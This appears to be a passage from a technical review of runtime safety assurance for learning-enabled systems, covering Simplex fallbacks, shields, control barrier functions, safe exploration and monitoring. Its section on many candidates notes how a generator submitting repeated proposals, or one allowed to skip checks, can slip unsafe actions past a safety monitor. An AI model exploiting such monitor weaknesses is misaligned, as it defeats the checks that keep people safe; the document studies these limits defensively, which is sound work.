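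The advanced controller proposes one command, and the baseline controller adds further commands to complete the plan. For the rover, the plan might be to hold speed for one period, then brake, then stand still. The decision module simulates the plan. If the system stays safe throughout, and would stay safe if the last command were repeated forever, the module stores the plan and carries out its first command. If the plan fails this check, or the check does not finish in time, the module carries out the next command of the plan it stored earlier.

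The induction is now on the stored plan. After the system executes the first command of a permanently safe plan, the rest of the plan is still permanently safe, and the module replaces it only with another plan that has passed the check. Both controllers can therefore be wrong or slow without making the system unsafe. A slow check only reduces performance, provided that a timer reliably interrupts it. But the system must start with a permanently safe plan.

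Mehmood and colleagues tested this on simulated F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. Their baseline controller used neural networks based on ACAS Xu, which was designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. When the networks alone controlled three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other. With the decision module and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the aircraft stayed at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the module changed the planned routes less because it allowed the aircraft to come as close as 1,600 feet, while the networks alone kept them at least 5,342 feet apart.

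With 15 aircraft, the closest approach was 1,500.5 feet. The module enforces the separation limit without adding a margin, so a small gust missing from the simulation could have brought aircraft closer than the limit allows. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. At that speed, a single processor could check only about seven seconds of flight for 15 aircraft in each two-second decision interval, so a real system would need faster or parallel computation.

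### The price of caution

As Musau and colleagues point out, a decision module that always chooses the safety controller is safe but defeats the purpose of the system. How much Simplex reduces performance depends largely on the size of the region proved recoverable. If that region is smaller than it could be, the fallback takes over unnecessarily.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) enlarges the region for a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its path. Whether the robot can recover depends on how sharply the path bends ahead. A region valid for every possible bend is small, so the method computes one region for each range of bends in advance, which takes about 100 minutes per fallback controller. During operation, the module combines only the regions for the bends just ahead.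 It also has two fallback controllers, one slower and one faster, and accepts a command if either could recover from the result.

In 1,000 simulated runs for each design, the robot was on average 41 centimetres off the path when the fallback had to take over if only the slower controller was available. The average was 39 centimetres with only the faster controller and 44 centimetres with both. Adding a second fallback therefore lets the robot stray only slightly farther before a takeover.

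Better information can also reduce unnecessary braking. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a monitor that finds obstacles by applying simple geometry to laser measurements and brakes if the car's neural network has missed one. Such monitors traditionally ignore all learned outputs, so this one has no lane information and also brakes for objects in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues let it use the network's lane detection. In simulations with a missed obstacle in the next lane, the share of routes completed rose from one in ten to seven in ten, with no collisions.

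The monitor may use a function only if that function is independent of obstacle detection, meaning that neither feeds into the other. If a function fed into the obstacle detector, one error in it could both hide an obstacle from the network and mislead the monitor. Independence here concerns only the flow of information, so errors in the two can still be correlated. In the experiment, one network produced both outputs from the same camera and laser data, so glare might cause errors in both.

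Suppose lane detection fails and the network also misses an obstacle. Suppose too that the lane error alone causes a crash with probability 0.1, that the missed obstacle would cause one with probability 0.9 unless the monitor intervenes, and that the lane error misleads the monitor half the time. With these invented figures, the formulas of Bansal and colleagues give a crash probability of 0.1 for the old monitor, about 0.51 for the new one and 0.91 with no monitor. They exclude this case from their guarantee by assuming that lane detection is correct, and they also assume working sensors and stationary obstacles.

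Even a fallback that never intervenes unnecessarily does not make the system correct. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty high-level commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint. The car completed 44 per cent of its missions with no protection. Adding a Simplex monitor did not change that figure, because the monitor checked only for driving hazards and detected none of the mission faults. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still complete its mission raised the figure to 73 per cent.

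### Wrong models and wrong sensors

Experiments by Jäger and colleagues (2026) also show how much the guarantee depends on the model. In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, checking one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead kept the robot within the limit of one metre from its path. When they injected steering faults into a real robot, the same check failed to keep any design within the limit, and the robot strayed 5 to 11 metres. The equations left out wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond.

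Predicting further ahead compensated for this. With a prediction of 10 periods, the design with two fallbacks still broke the limit three times, by up to 11 centimetres. With 15 periods, or 0.75 seconds, all designs stayed within 68 centimetres in 70 interventions. The module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, so computing time was not the problem.

The team found the figure of 15 by trial, so the result on the real robot is a measurement rather than a proof. If the interventions were independent and equally risky, 70 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Jäger and colleagues propose including slip and delay in the offline proof instead.

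Such a proof can be sensitive to the braking power it assumes. Under the rover's formula, the rover needs 20 centimetres to stop from top speed, but 40 on a wet floor that halves its braking power. If it starts to brake at a reading of 41 centimetres on the wet floor, it stops 1 centimetre from the obstacle and may touch it, because part of the obstacle may stick out by that much.

Sensor errors have similar effects. If the true speed is 10 per cent higher than the measured speed, the stopping distance is 21 per cent longer than calculated. Engineers can allow for limited errors by using the highest speed and the shortest distance consistent with the readings, but this shrinks the region again. A separate fallback does not help if both controllers and the decision module rely on a sensor whose failure goes undetected.

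### Many candidates and one check

Simplex originally checked one command per step. An evolutionary search or a language model can propose another candidate whenever the module rejects one, and this can defeat a check that seems reliable. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a statistical check that wrongly admits an unsafe candidate 5 per cent of the time. Suppose that all candidates are unsafe and that the errors are independent. The probability that at least one of k candidates passes is

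1 − 0.95ᵏ,

which is 40 per cent after 10 tries and 92 per cent after 50.

Errors that never coincide are worse than independent ones, because their probabilities add up to 50 per cent after 10 tries and 100 per cent after 20. If the check makes the same error on every candidate, the probability stays at 5 per cent. An engineer who knows only the error rate for one candidate cannot tell which case applies.

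This matters for evolutionary search, which works by repeated trial. A genetic algorithm may submit thousands of candidates, and if its fitness function rewards passing the check, selection favours candidates that exploit the check's errors. Engineers can divide the permitted risk by the number of candidates, as with DeltaIoT's 4,096 options, but must then limit that number in advance.

Wan and colleagues propose certifying the whole set of permitted actions at once. Suppose the rover's module estimates, with 95 per cent confidence, that the nearest obstacle is between 55 and 65 centimetres away. It then permits only commands that are safe at every distance in this range. If the true distance is in the range, all the permitted commands are safe, however many candidates the search tries. The risk stays at 5 per cent because only one estimate can be wrong.

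They prove that this is exactly the condition needed to limit the risk of executing an action outside the safe set, whatever proposes the actions. The worst possible generator has access to the true state and the whole permitted set, so it can execute an unsafe action whenever the set contains one, and only then. Its probability of executing an unsafe action therefore equals the probability that the permitted set contains one. Engineers can then replace or retrain the generator without repeating the safety argument, as long as it cannot bypass the module or influence what the module permits. For example, a rule that skips the check whenever the generator reports high confidence would let it bypass the module.

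The risk still accumulates over time. A system that makes ten decisions per second makes 36,000 in an hour. If the total risk for that hour is bounded by adding up the risks of single decisions, each decision's risk must be below about 3 in 100 million to keep the total below one in a thousand. Wan and colleagues instead use a range for the state with a single error probability, which covers the chance that the range is wrong at any point in the run. If the module computes the permitted set from this range by fixed rules, the set adds no statistical risk. The total risk is then at most that error probability plus the risk that the fallback's own proof fails.

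The range must also cover all quantities at once. If engineers combine separate 95 per cent intervals for 13 independent quantities, all 13 intervals are correct only 51 per cent of the time.

### What the sensors cannot distinguish

Certifying a set does not help if the sensors give the same readings in a safe and a dangerous situation. Suppose a delivery robot has to drive through a doorway that may be open or closed by a clean glass door. Driving on is safe only if the doorway is open. Wan and colleagues prove that

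α + β + δ ≥ 1.

Here α is the largest permitted probability that the module's set contains an unsafe action when the door is closed, and β is the largest permitted probability that the module prevents the robot from driving on when the doorway is open. δ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the distributions of readings in the two cases. This distance is the largest difference between the cases in the probability of any pattern of readings. It is 0 if the readings have the same distribution in both cases and 1 if they never overlap.

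The proof compares the probability that the module permits driving when the doorway is open, which is at least 1 − β, with the probability that it does so when the door is closed, which is at most α. The module receives only the readings, so these probabilities can differ by at most δ. Therefore 1 − β ≤ α + δ, which is the same inequality.

If the robot's laser passes through glass, δ is 0. A module that permits driving through 90 per cent of open doorways must then also permit driving into at least 90 per cent of closed glass doors. Adding a sound sensor might raise δ to 0.8, which would lower that minimum to 10 per cent. For the module to permit driving into only 0.1 per cent of closed glass doors and still permit 90 per cent of open doorways, δ would have to be at least 0.899. Better software cannot overcome this limit, and more readings help only if some reading differs between open doorways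 and closed glass doors.

Engineers can still make the robot safe by choosing a route without glass doors, or by permitting only actions that are safe in both cases, such as moving forward so slowly that touching the glass does no harm. If no such action exists, the robot has to use its fallback.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses the same division of roles to protect fighter aircraft, with the human pilot as the unverified controller. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system pulls it up. Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths occur when pilots fly their aircraft into the ground. This can happen when pilots lose their bearings, or lose consciousness in a tight turn.

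The US Air Force began installing the system on F-16s in September 2014, and according to Air & Space Forces Magazine it saved two pilots within four months. Fighter Sweep describes a case in which the automatic recovery began at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, and the aircraft recovered fully less than 30 seconds after the loss of control. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft in 12 incidents. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because it is older, and states that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes.

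This is good evidence that a fallback can work outside the laboratory. It does not give a failure rate, because a count of saves leaves out both unnecessary recoveries and the crashes that the system failed to prevent. The 98 per cent figure comes from an organisation that helped to develop the system.

The Simplex proof also assumes that the unverified controller cannot bypass the fallback. Auto GCAS does not meet this assumption, because the pilot, who acts as the unverified controller, can override it, according to Defence Blog. An override may be sensible for a pilot who has information the system lacks, but engineers would have to remove or restrict it for a learning controller.

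The record so far concerns human pilots, who mostly approach the ground by mistake. A learning controller rewarded for low flight might constantly fly close to the limit, which would test the fallback far more often. This question is becoming practical, since Military Embedded Systems' *AI-controlled F-16 begins autonomous flight testing for DARPA* reports that an AI agent has begun to control a modified F-16 in flight. Aviation Week also reports that the US Navy is about to fit Auto GCAS to two more types of aircraft.

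### Systems that cannot stop

The rover's proof is simple because a stationary rover is safe, but an aircraft in flight has no state that stays safe indefinitely. In the F-16 simulations, the first stored plan was for every aircraft to fly in circles forever, which works only because the model does not include fuel. On a real aircraft, such a plan is safe for a limited time, and something else has to land the aircraft before the fuel runs out.

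Some actions cannot be undone. Phan and colleagues also tested an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes but cannot remove it after an excessive dose, so its baseline controller can do no more than turn the pump off. The decision module must therefore simulate what the insulin already in the body will do, and reject a dose while turning the pump off would still keep the patient safe. If the simulated patient absorbs insulin more slowly than the real one, the module may act too late.

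This fallback also protects only against low blood sugar, the one danger the proof covers. If the pump stayed off, blood sugar would eventually rise too high, which the proof does not count as a violation. To cover both dangers, engineers would need a recoverable region from which the fallback can avoid both, and such a region may not exist for some patients after some meals.

DeltaIoT's fail-safe setting has a similar problem. It kept packet loss low in the 12-hour test but would drain the batteries sooner, and no one has proved that it meets the 10 per cent limit under the heavy interference that would trigger it. If engineers could prove this for a stated level of interference, they could guarantee the limit until the batteries run out, which would give staff a known amount of time to repair the network.

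## Can a system learn by trial and error without becoming unsafe?

In reinforcement learning, a component learns by trial and error. At each step, the learner observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. It adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to increase the expected total reward over time. To find good actions, it has to explore, which means trying actions whose results are not yet known.

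Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) give the example of a hot water tank in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. The learner opens and closes the inlet valve. The heater's energy use depends on the water level, but nobody has worked out how, so the learner can find the level that uses the least energy only by trying different ones. Without other knowledge, it also has to flood the room to learn not to open the valve when the tank is nearly full. Many researchers assume that training takes place in a simulator, where a flood does no damage, but a self-adaptive system that keeps learning during operation would flood a real room.

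### A limit on average cost

Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost signal that rises when something bad happens. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) defines the task as finding the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost is at most a limit d.

An expected cost is an average, so a policy can meet a limit on it and still fail catastrophically. Suppose a delivery robot has an expected-cost limit of 25 per trip, where scraping a kerb costs 1 and hitting a person costs 1,000. A policy that scrapes 20 kerbs on every trip has an expected cost of 20. A policy that never touches a kerb but hits a person on 2 per cent of trips has the same expected cost. Raising the cost of a collision to 100,000 lowers the permitted rate to one in 4,000 trips, but a fleet making 4,000 trips a day could still hit one person a day within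 the limit.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) show in *SB-TRPO* that a system can have a low average cost and still violate safety constraints in many episodes. They trained 11 constrained methods on simulated robots, with five runs each, and counted the episodes without a single violation. When a robot had to drive to a goal among hazards, their own method had a mean cost of 18, below the benchmark's usual limit of 25, but only 68 per cent of episodes were free of violations. On a swimming task with a speed limit, two older methods had similar mean costs of 6.3 and 6.5, but 33 and 57 per cent of their episodes, respectively, were free of violations, with large differences between runs. No method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, even though Wagner and colleagues had set the cost limit to zero for all ten older methods.

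### Why training breaks the limit

Many constrained methods subtract a weighted penalty for unsafe behaviour from the reward. The weight rises while the measured amount of unsafe behaviour is above the limit and falls while it is below. The learner therefore usually has to exceed the limit before the weight becomes large enough to change what it does.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) instead restricts how far each update can change the policy. Achiam and colleagues prove that after an update

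expected cost ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)².

Here δ is the largest permitted change in the policy, and γ is the discount factor, which gives a cost t steps ahead the weight γᵗ. ε measures how much the new policy's next action can change the expected cost in the worst state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the permitted overshoot is 140. If a single step can cost at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so every policy satisfies the bound at these settings. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that bounds of this kind loosen as γ approaches 1 unless the updates shrink, and that they omit the error in estimating costs from samples. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that would never break the limit, but its steps would be too small to be practical.

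Some constrained methods overshot the safety limit in recent tests. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) trained seven such methods for 500 million steps on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten runs each and a limit of 25. PPO-Lagrangian, which uses an adjustable penalty, ended within the limit in 23 of the 24 task-level combinations, but earned the highest reward of any safe method in only two. P3O earned the highest safe reward in eight, but ended above the limit in seven.

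The final figures also leave out violations earlier in training. Tomilin and colleagues trained four methods on a task in which a humanoid robot had to move forward without exceeding a speed limit. All four ended within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it earlier, P3O by an average of more than 25 over the whole of training. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) trained three methods for only a million steps on a simulated racing task with the same cost limit. At the middle level of difficulty, every run was still above the limit at the end, with mean costs from 45 to 133.

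When a system learns in operation, the violations it commits while learning happen in the real world. In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026), learners with a limit on expected cost committed between 533 and 1,416 violations in 8,000 simulated training missions, and half of the 12 runs were still over the limit at the end. A learner whose exploration was limited to a violation rate of about 5 per cent committed 317 to 332. Limiting exploration made the number of violations predictable, which is useful if each violation is tolerable.

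### Building a shield for a water tank

A shield blocks or replaces any action that could lead to a safety violation. Engineers compute the shield from a formal model before learning starts. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. They build its shield in four steps.

1. **Model.** The open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and users draw off 0 to 1. The level therefore changes by between 0 and +2 litres per second with the valve open, and by between −1 and 0 with it closed. The model needs only these limits, not probabilities.
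2. **Safety property.** In temporal logic, the property is G(level > 0) and G(level < 100). To reduce wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds.
3. **Game.** The algorithm treats the problem as a game against an opponent who always picks the worst possible flow. It marks every state with an empty or full tank as lost. It then marks every state in which each available action could lead to a lost state, and repeats this until it finds no more. If the valve has to stay open for one more second, levels of 98 and above are lost, because 2 litres could arrive. With two more seconds, levels of 96 and above are lost, and with three, levels of 94 and above.
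4. **Permitted actions.** In every state that is not lost, the shield permits the actions that cannot lead to a lost state.

The table gives the result for whole litres, when the valve has kept its setting long enough to change.

| Level (litres) | If the valve is closed | If the valve is open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | must open | must stay open |
| 2 to 3 | may open or stay closed | must stay open |
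| 4 to 93 | may open or stay closed | may close or stay open |
| 94 to 97 | must stay closed | may close or stay open |
| 98 to 99 | must stay closed | must close |

The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues has the same thresholds of 4 and 93 litres. Their full game has 602 states, and their program computed the shield in under a second. The states that are not lost correspond to the recoverable region in Simplex. The shield blocks the valve from opening at 94 litres, well before an overflow, because the valve might still be unable to close at 98 litres.

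A shield can give the learner a list of permitted actions to choose from, or let it propose any action and replace unsafe ones. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that with either design, every run satisfies the safety property during and after training, whatever the learner does. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if the model allows some course of events in which that action leads to a violation.

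The theorem has premises much like those of Simplex. The system must start in a state that is not lost, the model must cover everything the surroundings can do, and the shield must receive the true state in time. If a pressure surge that the model omits raises the inflow to 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres can add 9 litres before the valve is free to close, and the tank overflows. A delayed reading can also break the guarantee. If a reading of 97 litres is one second old, the tank may already hold 99, and keeping the valve open for another second could make it overflow.

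The computation needed for a shield grows linearly with the number of states, according to *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023). But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components, so a game for ten independent tanks would have 602¹⁰ states, or about 6 × 10²⁷. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) addresses this by building a large shield from smaller ones.

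In one experiment, Alshiekh and colleagues trained a simulated car to drive around a block. They computed the shield in two seconds from a model that recorded only which side of the car was near a wall. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded one, which was still crashing when training ended.

### Shields that permit some risk

In some systems every action carries a risk, so the game would leave nothing permitted. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe shields for this case. Their tool uses a model with probabilities and calculates the risk of each action a in each state s:

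risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (lowest achievable risk from s′).

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The shield permits an action if its risk is at most a threshold, such as 0.01. If no action qualifies, it permits the least risky one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) instead compares each action with the safest one available, so its shield always permits the safest action, however dangerous.

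This guarantee is much weaker than it may seem, because the formula assumes that the learner behaves as safely as possible after the current action. Suppose a robot walks along a cliff edge, where each step has a 1 per cent chance of a fall, and it could always step away from the edge without risk. The formula then assigns each step along the edge a risk of 0.01, so the shield permits every one. Over 100 such steps, the probability of a fall is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A threshold low enough to forbid those steps would force the robot to walk further from the edge.

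Pranger and Könighofer tested shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 in a small grid world where the learner could slip into lava, averaging five runs for each setting. With either shield, the learner committed only a few violations and reached a high reward early. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In a second grid world, the learner had to avoid a moving adversary. For this test, they set the threshold to zero and assumed the worst possible adversary, and the shielded learner consistently avoided it. Their tool stores every state of the model separately, so it can handle only small state spaces.

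### Control barrier functions

A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so they do not form a finite game unless engineers divide them into steps. A control barrier function avoids this. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. A command is acceptable if it satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The system may approach the boundary, but ever more slowly, and at the boundary itself h may not fall at all. If the condition always holds, h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt), so a system that starts inside the safe set never leaves it.

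The filter carries out the acceptable command closest to the one the learner proposes. For many machines, the rate of change of h depends linearly on the command, so finding the closest acceptable command is a small optimisation problem that a processor can solve in every control cycle.

For example, a robot driving towards a wall must stay at least 20 centimetres away. If x is its distance from the wall in metres and v is its speed, then dx/dt = −v. With h = x − 0.2, the condition becomes v ≤ α(x − 0.2), and the filter applies the smaller of the proposed speed and this limit. In the table, α is 2 per second and the learner always proposes 0.8 metres per second.

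| Distance from the wall | Highest acceptable speed | Speed carried out |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1.6 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.8 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 0.4 m | 0.4 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 0 | 0 |

The learner can propose any action, but the proof holds only if the robot can follow the filter's speed limit, which takes a deceleration of αv. At 0.8 metres per second and α = 2, that is 1.6 metres per second squared, which equals the maximum deceleration of the rover that Phan and colleagues simulated. With α = 4, the filter would allow full speed up to 40 centimetres from the wall and then require twice the deceleration the rover can achieve. For a vehicle with limited brakes, engineers therefore include the stopping distance in h.

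The proof also assumes that the filter acts continuously. Suppose it acts every 0.1 seconds and α is 20. When the robot is 3 centimetres from the boundary, the filter permits a speed of 0.6 metres per second, so the robot can end up 3 centimetres past the boundary before the filter acts again. In this example, the robot cannot cross the boundary if α times the control period is at most 1. Errors in the model require a separate margin. If a sloping floor can push the robot towards the wall at up to 0.1 metres per second, engineers have to subtract 0.1 metres per second from the speed limit, and the robot must be able to reverse when it reaches the boundary.

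Finding a valid h is usually the hard part, since it requires knowing the states from which the machine can still be kept safe. In 2019 Richard Cheng and colleagues combined a barrier filter with reinforcement learning and reported that the combination maintained safety throughout learning on a simulated pendulum and a simulated line of cars.

### What a filter costs the learner

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect safety filter does not prevent a learner from finding the best safe policy, although engineers often fear that filters will. A perfect filter changes a command only if the command would take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can be kept safe. Training with such a filter never causes a violation. With the filter in place, a learning algorithm that would normally converge to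 the best policy converges to one that performs as well as the best policy that is always safe. These guarantees require that the surroundings do not change over time and that every training episode starts inside the safe set.

No known practical method gives a perfect filter for a complex machine. Oh and colleagues write that the exact calculation does not scale beyond six continuous state variables, while their test robot supplied more than 40 measurements. They therefore trained two approximate filters for a simulated car, neither using a barrier function. One filter relied on a neural network's estimate of whether a state is safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by a learned braking policy, and permitted the action only if the simulated car stopped safely.

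The experiments covered two tasks, with five runs each of 100,000 steps on one and 150,000 on the other. The filter that simulated a stop had no violations in either task, but this result depends on an accurate simulation and on a stationary car being safe. The filter that used a neural estimate allowed some violations, though fewer than either of two comparison methods, one of which was CPO. Final rewards with the filters matched or exceeded those without them. On a task that rewarded fast driving close to a wall, the filter that simulated a stop also sped up learning, probably because the learner spent less time crashing. The black-box version of Simplex also relies on checking the outcome of a learned fallback in this way.

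### Letting the safe set grow

All these shields and filters need a model that covers the real system's behavior. If engineers know little about the system, a cautious model allows the learner very few actions. Another approach starts with a small set of actions known to be safe and enlarges it as measurements come in.

SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015, tunes a system's settings by trial and error, using earlier measurements to work out which settings are safe to try next. Suppose a robot must stay within 10 centimetres of its path, and how its deviation depends on its speed is unknown. Its engineers know that 0.5 metres per second is safe, that the deviation rises by at most 20 centimetres for each extra metre per second, and that measurements are accurate to within 1 centimetre. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot measures a deviation of 4 centimetres, so the true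 value is at most 5. Speeding up to 0.75 can add at most another 5 centimetres, so every speed up to 0.75 must be safe. The robot tries 0.75 and measures 6 centimetres, which extends the safe range to 0.90. A measurement of 8 centimetres there extends it to 0.95.

SafeOpt replaces the fixed error of 1 centimetre with the confidence limits of a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an error range for every setting. It measures where it could find a better setting or enlarge the safe set. The guarantee holds with high probability, but only if the smoothness assumption is right. If the robot's frame resonates and the deviation rises by 60 centimetres per metre per second, the first step to 0.75 metres per second could take the robot up to 20 centimetres off its path. The method also cannot cross an unsafe gap, so if speeds around 1.4 are safe but those around 1.1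 are not, it never tests the faster ones.

Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, apply the idea to a policy and the motion of the machine it controls. They start with a policy that can bring the machine back to its target from a small region around it. They use a Lyapunov function to prove that the machine returns, even if its true motion differs from the model by as much as the error range allows. As the learner gathers data inside this region, the error range shrinks, and the proof then covers a larger region and a better policy. With high probability, the estimated region always lies inside the true one. They used the method to train a neural network to balance a simulated pendulum, which never fell, an encouraging result for a system with only two state variables.

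Engineers need to start with a safe policy or region, a rough model, and justified limits on noise and on how abruptly the unknown part can change. Computing time is also an obstacle because, in a standard Gaussian process, it grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Ten times as much data therefore takes about a thousand times as long.

Newer methods apply the same principle to shields. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a shield that maintains the required probability of safety under every model that fits the data. This guarantee holds with a stated confidence during and after learning, and the shield permits more actions as the data narrow the range of models. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) accepts a new safe set only after a certification test on separate data, and it too needs an initial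 safe set. A shield also limits its own improvement, because the learner gathers no data about the actions it forbids. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore also has to let the learner explore forbidden actions, which trades some safety for information.

Each new estimate also carries some risk of error. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), the shield has a safety budget, which is the risk of error allowed in each episode. It uses part of this budget whenever it tightens its limits based on measurements to permit bolder actions. The budgets add up across episodes, so if each is one in 10,000, the bound on the total risk reaches 100% after 10,000 episodes and is no longer informative.

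### Testing a policy before deploying it

High-confidence policy improvement keeps the current policy in use until a statistical test shows that a new one is good enough. In 2015 Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh proposed a method in which the user chooses a minimum performance and a confidence level. The program searches for a better policy with one part of the recorded data, then uses the rest to test whether that policy meets the minimum at the chosen confidence level. The new policy does not have to run during the test, because the program can reweight data that the old one produced.

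Suppose a delivery robot takes a short route on 10 per cent of its trips and a long route on the other 90 per cent. It arrives on time on 90 per cent of short trips and 70 per cent of long ones, so 72 per cent of all deliveries are on time. A new policy would take the short route on 90 per cent of trips. To estimate its performance from the old records, the program multiplies the result of each short trip by 0.9/0.1 = 9 and the result of each long trip by 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. The average of these weighted results is 88 per cent, the correct figure for the new policy.

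The large weights make the estimate noisy. Under Hoeffding's inequality, which is related to the bound used in statistical model checking, the chance that an average of n results between 0 and b is too high by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²/b²). Here b is 9. If the estimate for the new policy is 88 per cent, the program needs about 4,740 recorded trips to show with 95 per cent confidence that the true figure is at least 72 per cent. If the robot tried the new policy itself, b would be 1 and 59 trips would be enough, but it would be using an untested policy.

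The weights of successive decisions multiply. If each trip involved ten such choices, its weight could reach 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, and this bound would be useless. Thomas and colleagues also offer tests that need far less data, such as Student's t-test, but the confidence levels of these tests are approximate. They tried the method on a grid world, on a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley, and on real data from digital marketing, where each customer generates a separate record and a poor policy does limited harm.

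Like the limit in constrained learning, the guarantee applies to an average. The new policy could deliver more parcels on time but hit a pedestrian once in 10,000 trips, and the 4,740 records might well not reveal this risk. Testing the collision rate separately would take far more data. Even if engineers ran the new policy itself, they would need about 30,000 collision-free trips to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000. The risk of a mistake also grows with every replacement, as it does with repeated runtime checks. In addition, the records must come from the conditions in which the new policy will run.

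### Does the learner come to depend on its shield?

A learner can earn a high reward under a shield without learning anything about safety. Suppose the tank's learner proposes "open" at every step. The shield closes the valve at 98 or 99 litres, keeps it closed until the level has fallen to 93, and then lets the learner open it again. If keeping the tank nearly full earns a high reward, this policy performs very well. Without the shield, the same policy could flood the room within 25 seconds if the tank started half full.

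Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways for a learner to treat an action that the shield has replaced. If the learner credits its own proposal with the replacement's reward, unsafe proposals can become part of its best policy. If it penalizes the proposal, it learns to avoid unsafe actions but is not guaranteed to avoid them all. They conclude that the shield must stay active after training in both cases. The pendulum experiment of Phan and colleagues is strong evidence for using penalties, but 1,000 clean runs on one pendulum do not prove that a learner trained this way is safe.

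Penalizing a learner for actions that the safety filter corrects may make it safer without the filter, but can also make it worse at its task. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, a learner found the shortest path only when it received no penalty for corrected actions and could submit a ranked list of three actions. Oh and colleagues' theorem needs no penalty because it treats the filter as part of the environment, but it applies to the learned policy only if the same filter stays in place.

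Adding a shield after training causes a different problem. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the learner's policy is no longer the best one, because the shielded environment differs from the one used in training. In the paper's method, the system simulates further training with the shield before it acts. The same problem arises when engineers replace one shield with another, for example after new data have enlarged the safe set. The system remains safe if the new shield is valid, but the learner may need retraining before it performs well again.

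The shield is still necessary after training ends. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) notes that learners that keep exploring may still violate safety, and that a reward may not reflect the safety property at all. For example, rewarding a car for arriving with enough fuel does not teach it to avoid collisions. Engineers who rely on a shield therefore have to maintain it for as long as the learner is in use. They also have to plan for its failure by testing what the learner does without it, preferably in a simulator.

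## How can a system tell that the assumptions behind its guarantee have failed?

A shield or a trusted fallback is proven to keep a system safe only while certain assumptions hold. A pressure surge in the water tank, for example, can make them false, and the proof provides no way to detect this. Engineers therefore add runtime monitors, which are programs that check assumptions and requirements against measurements while the system runs.

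### What to watch

| What to monitor | Example of an assumption or requirement | Possible signal |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Camera images resemble the test images | A score for how unusual each image is |
| The learned component's outputs | Position estimates change smoothly | The jump between successive estimates |
| Fit between model and plant | The rover can brake at 1.6 metres per second squared | Measured deceleration |
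| Timing | The decision module answers within 0.1 seconds | The duration of each check |
| Requirements | DeltaIoT loses at most 10 per cent of its packets | Measured packet loss |

Monitoring the requirement itself detects failures from any cause, but only after they have begun. The checks in the other four rows can give earlier warning, though they cover only the assumptions someone has listed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that engineers write down, for each condition, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has authority to resolve the event.

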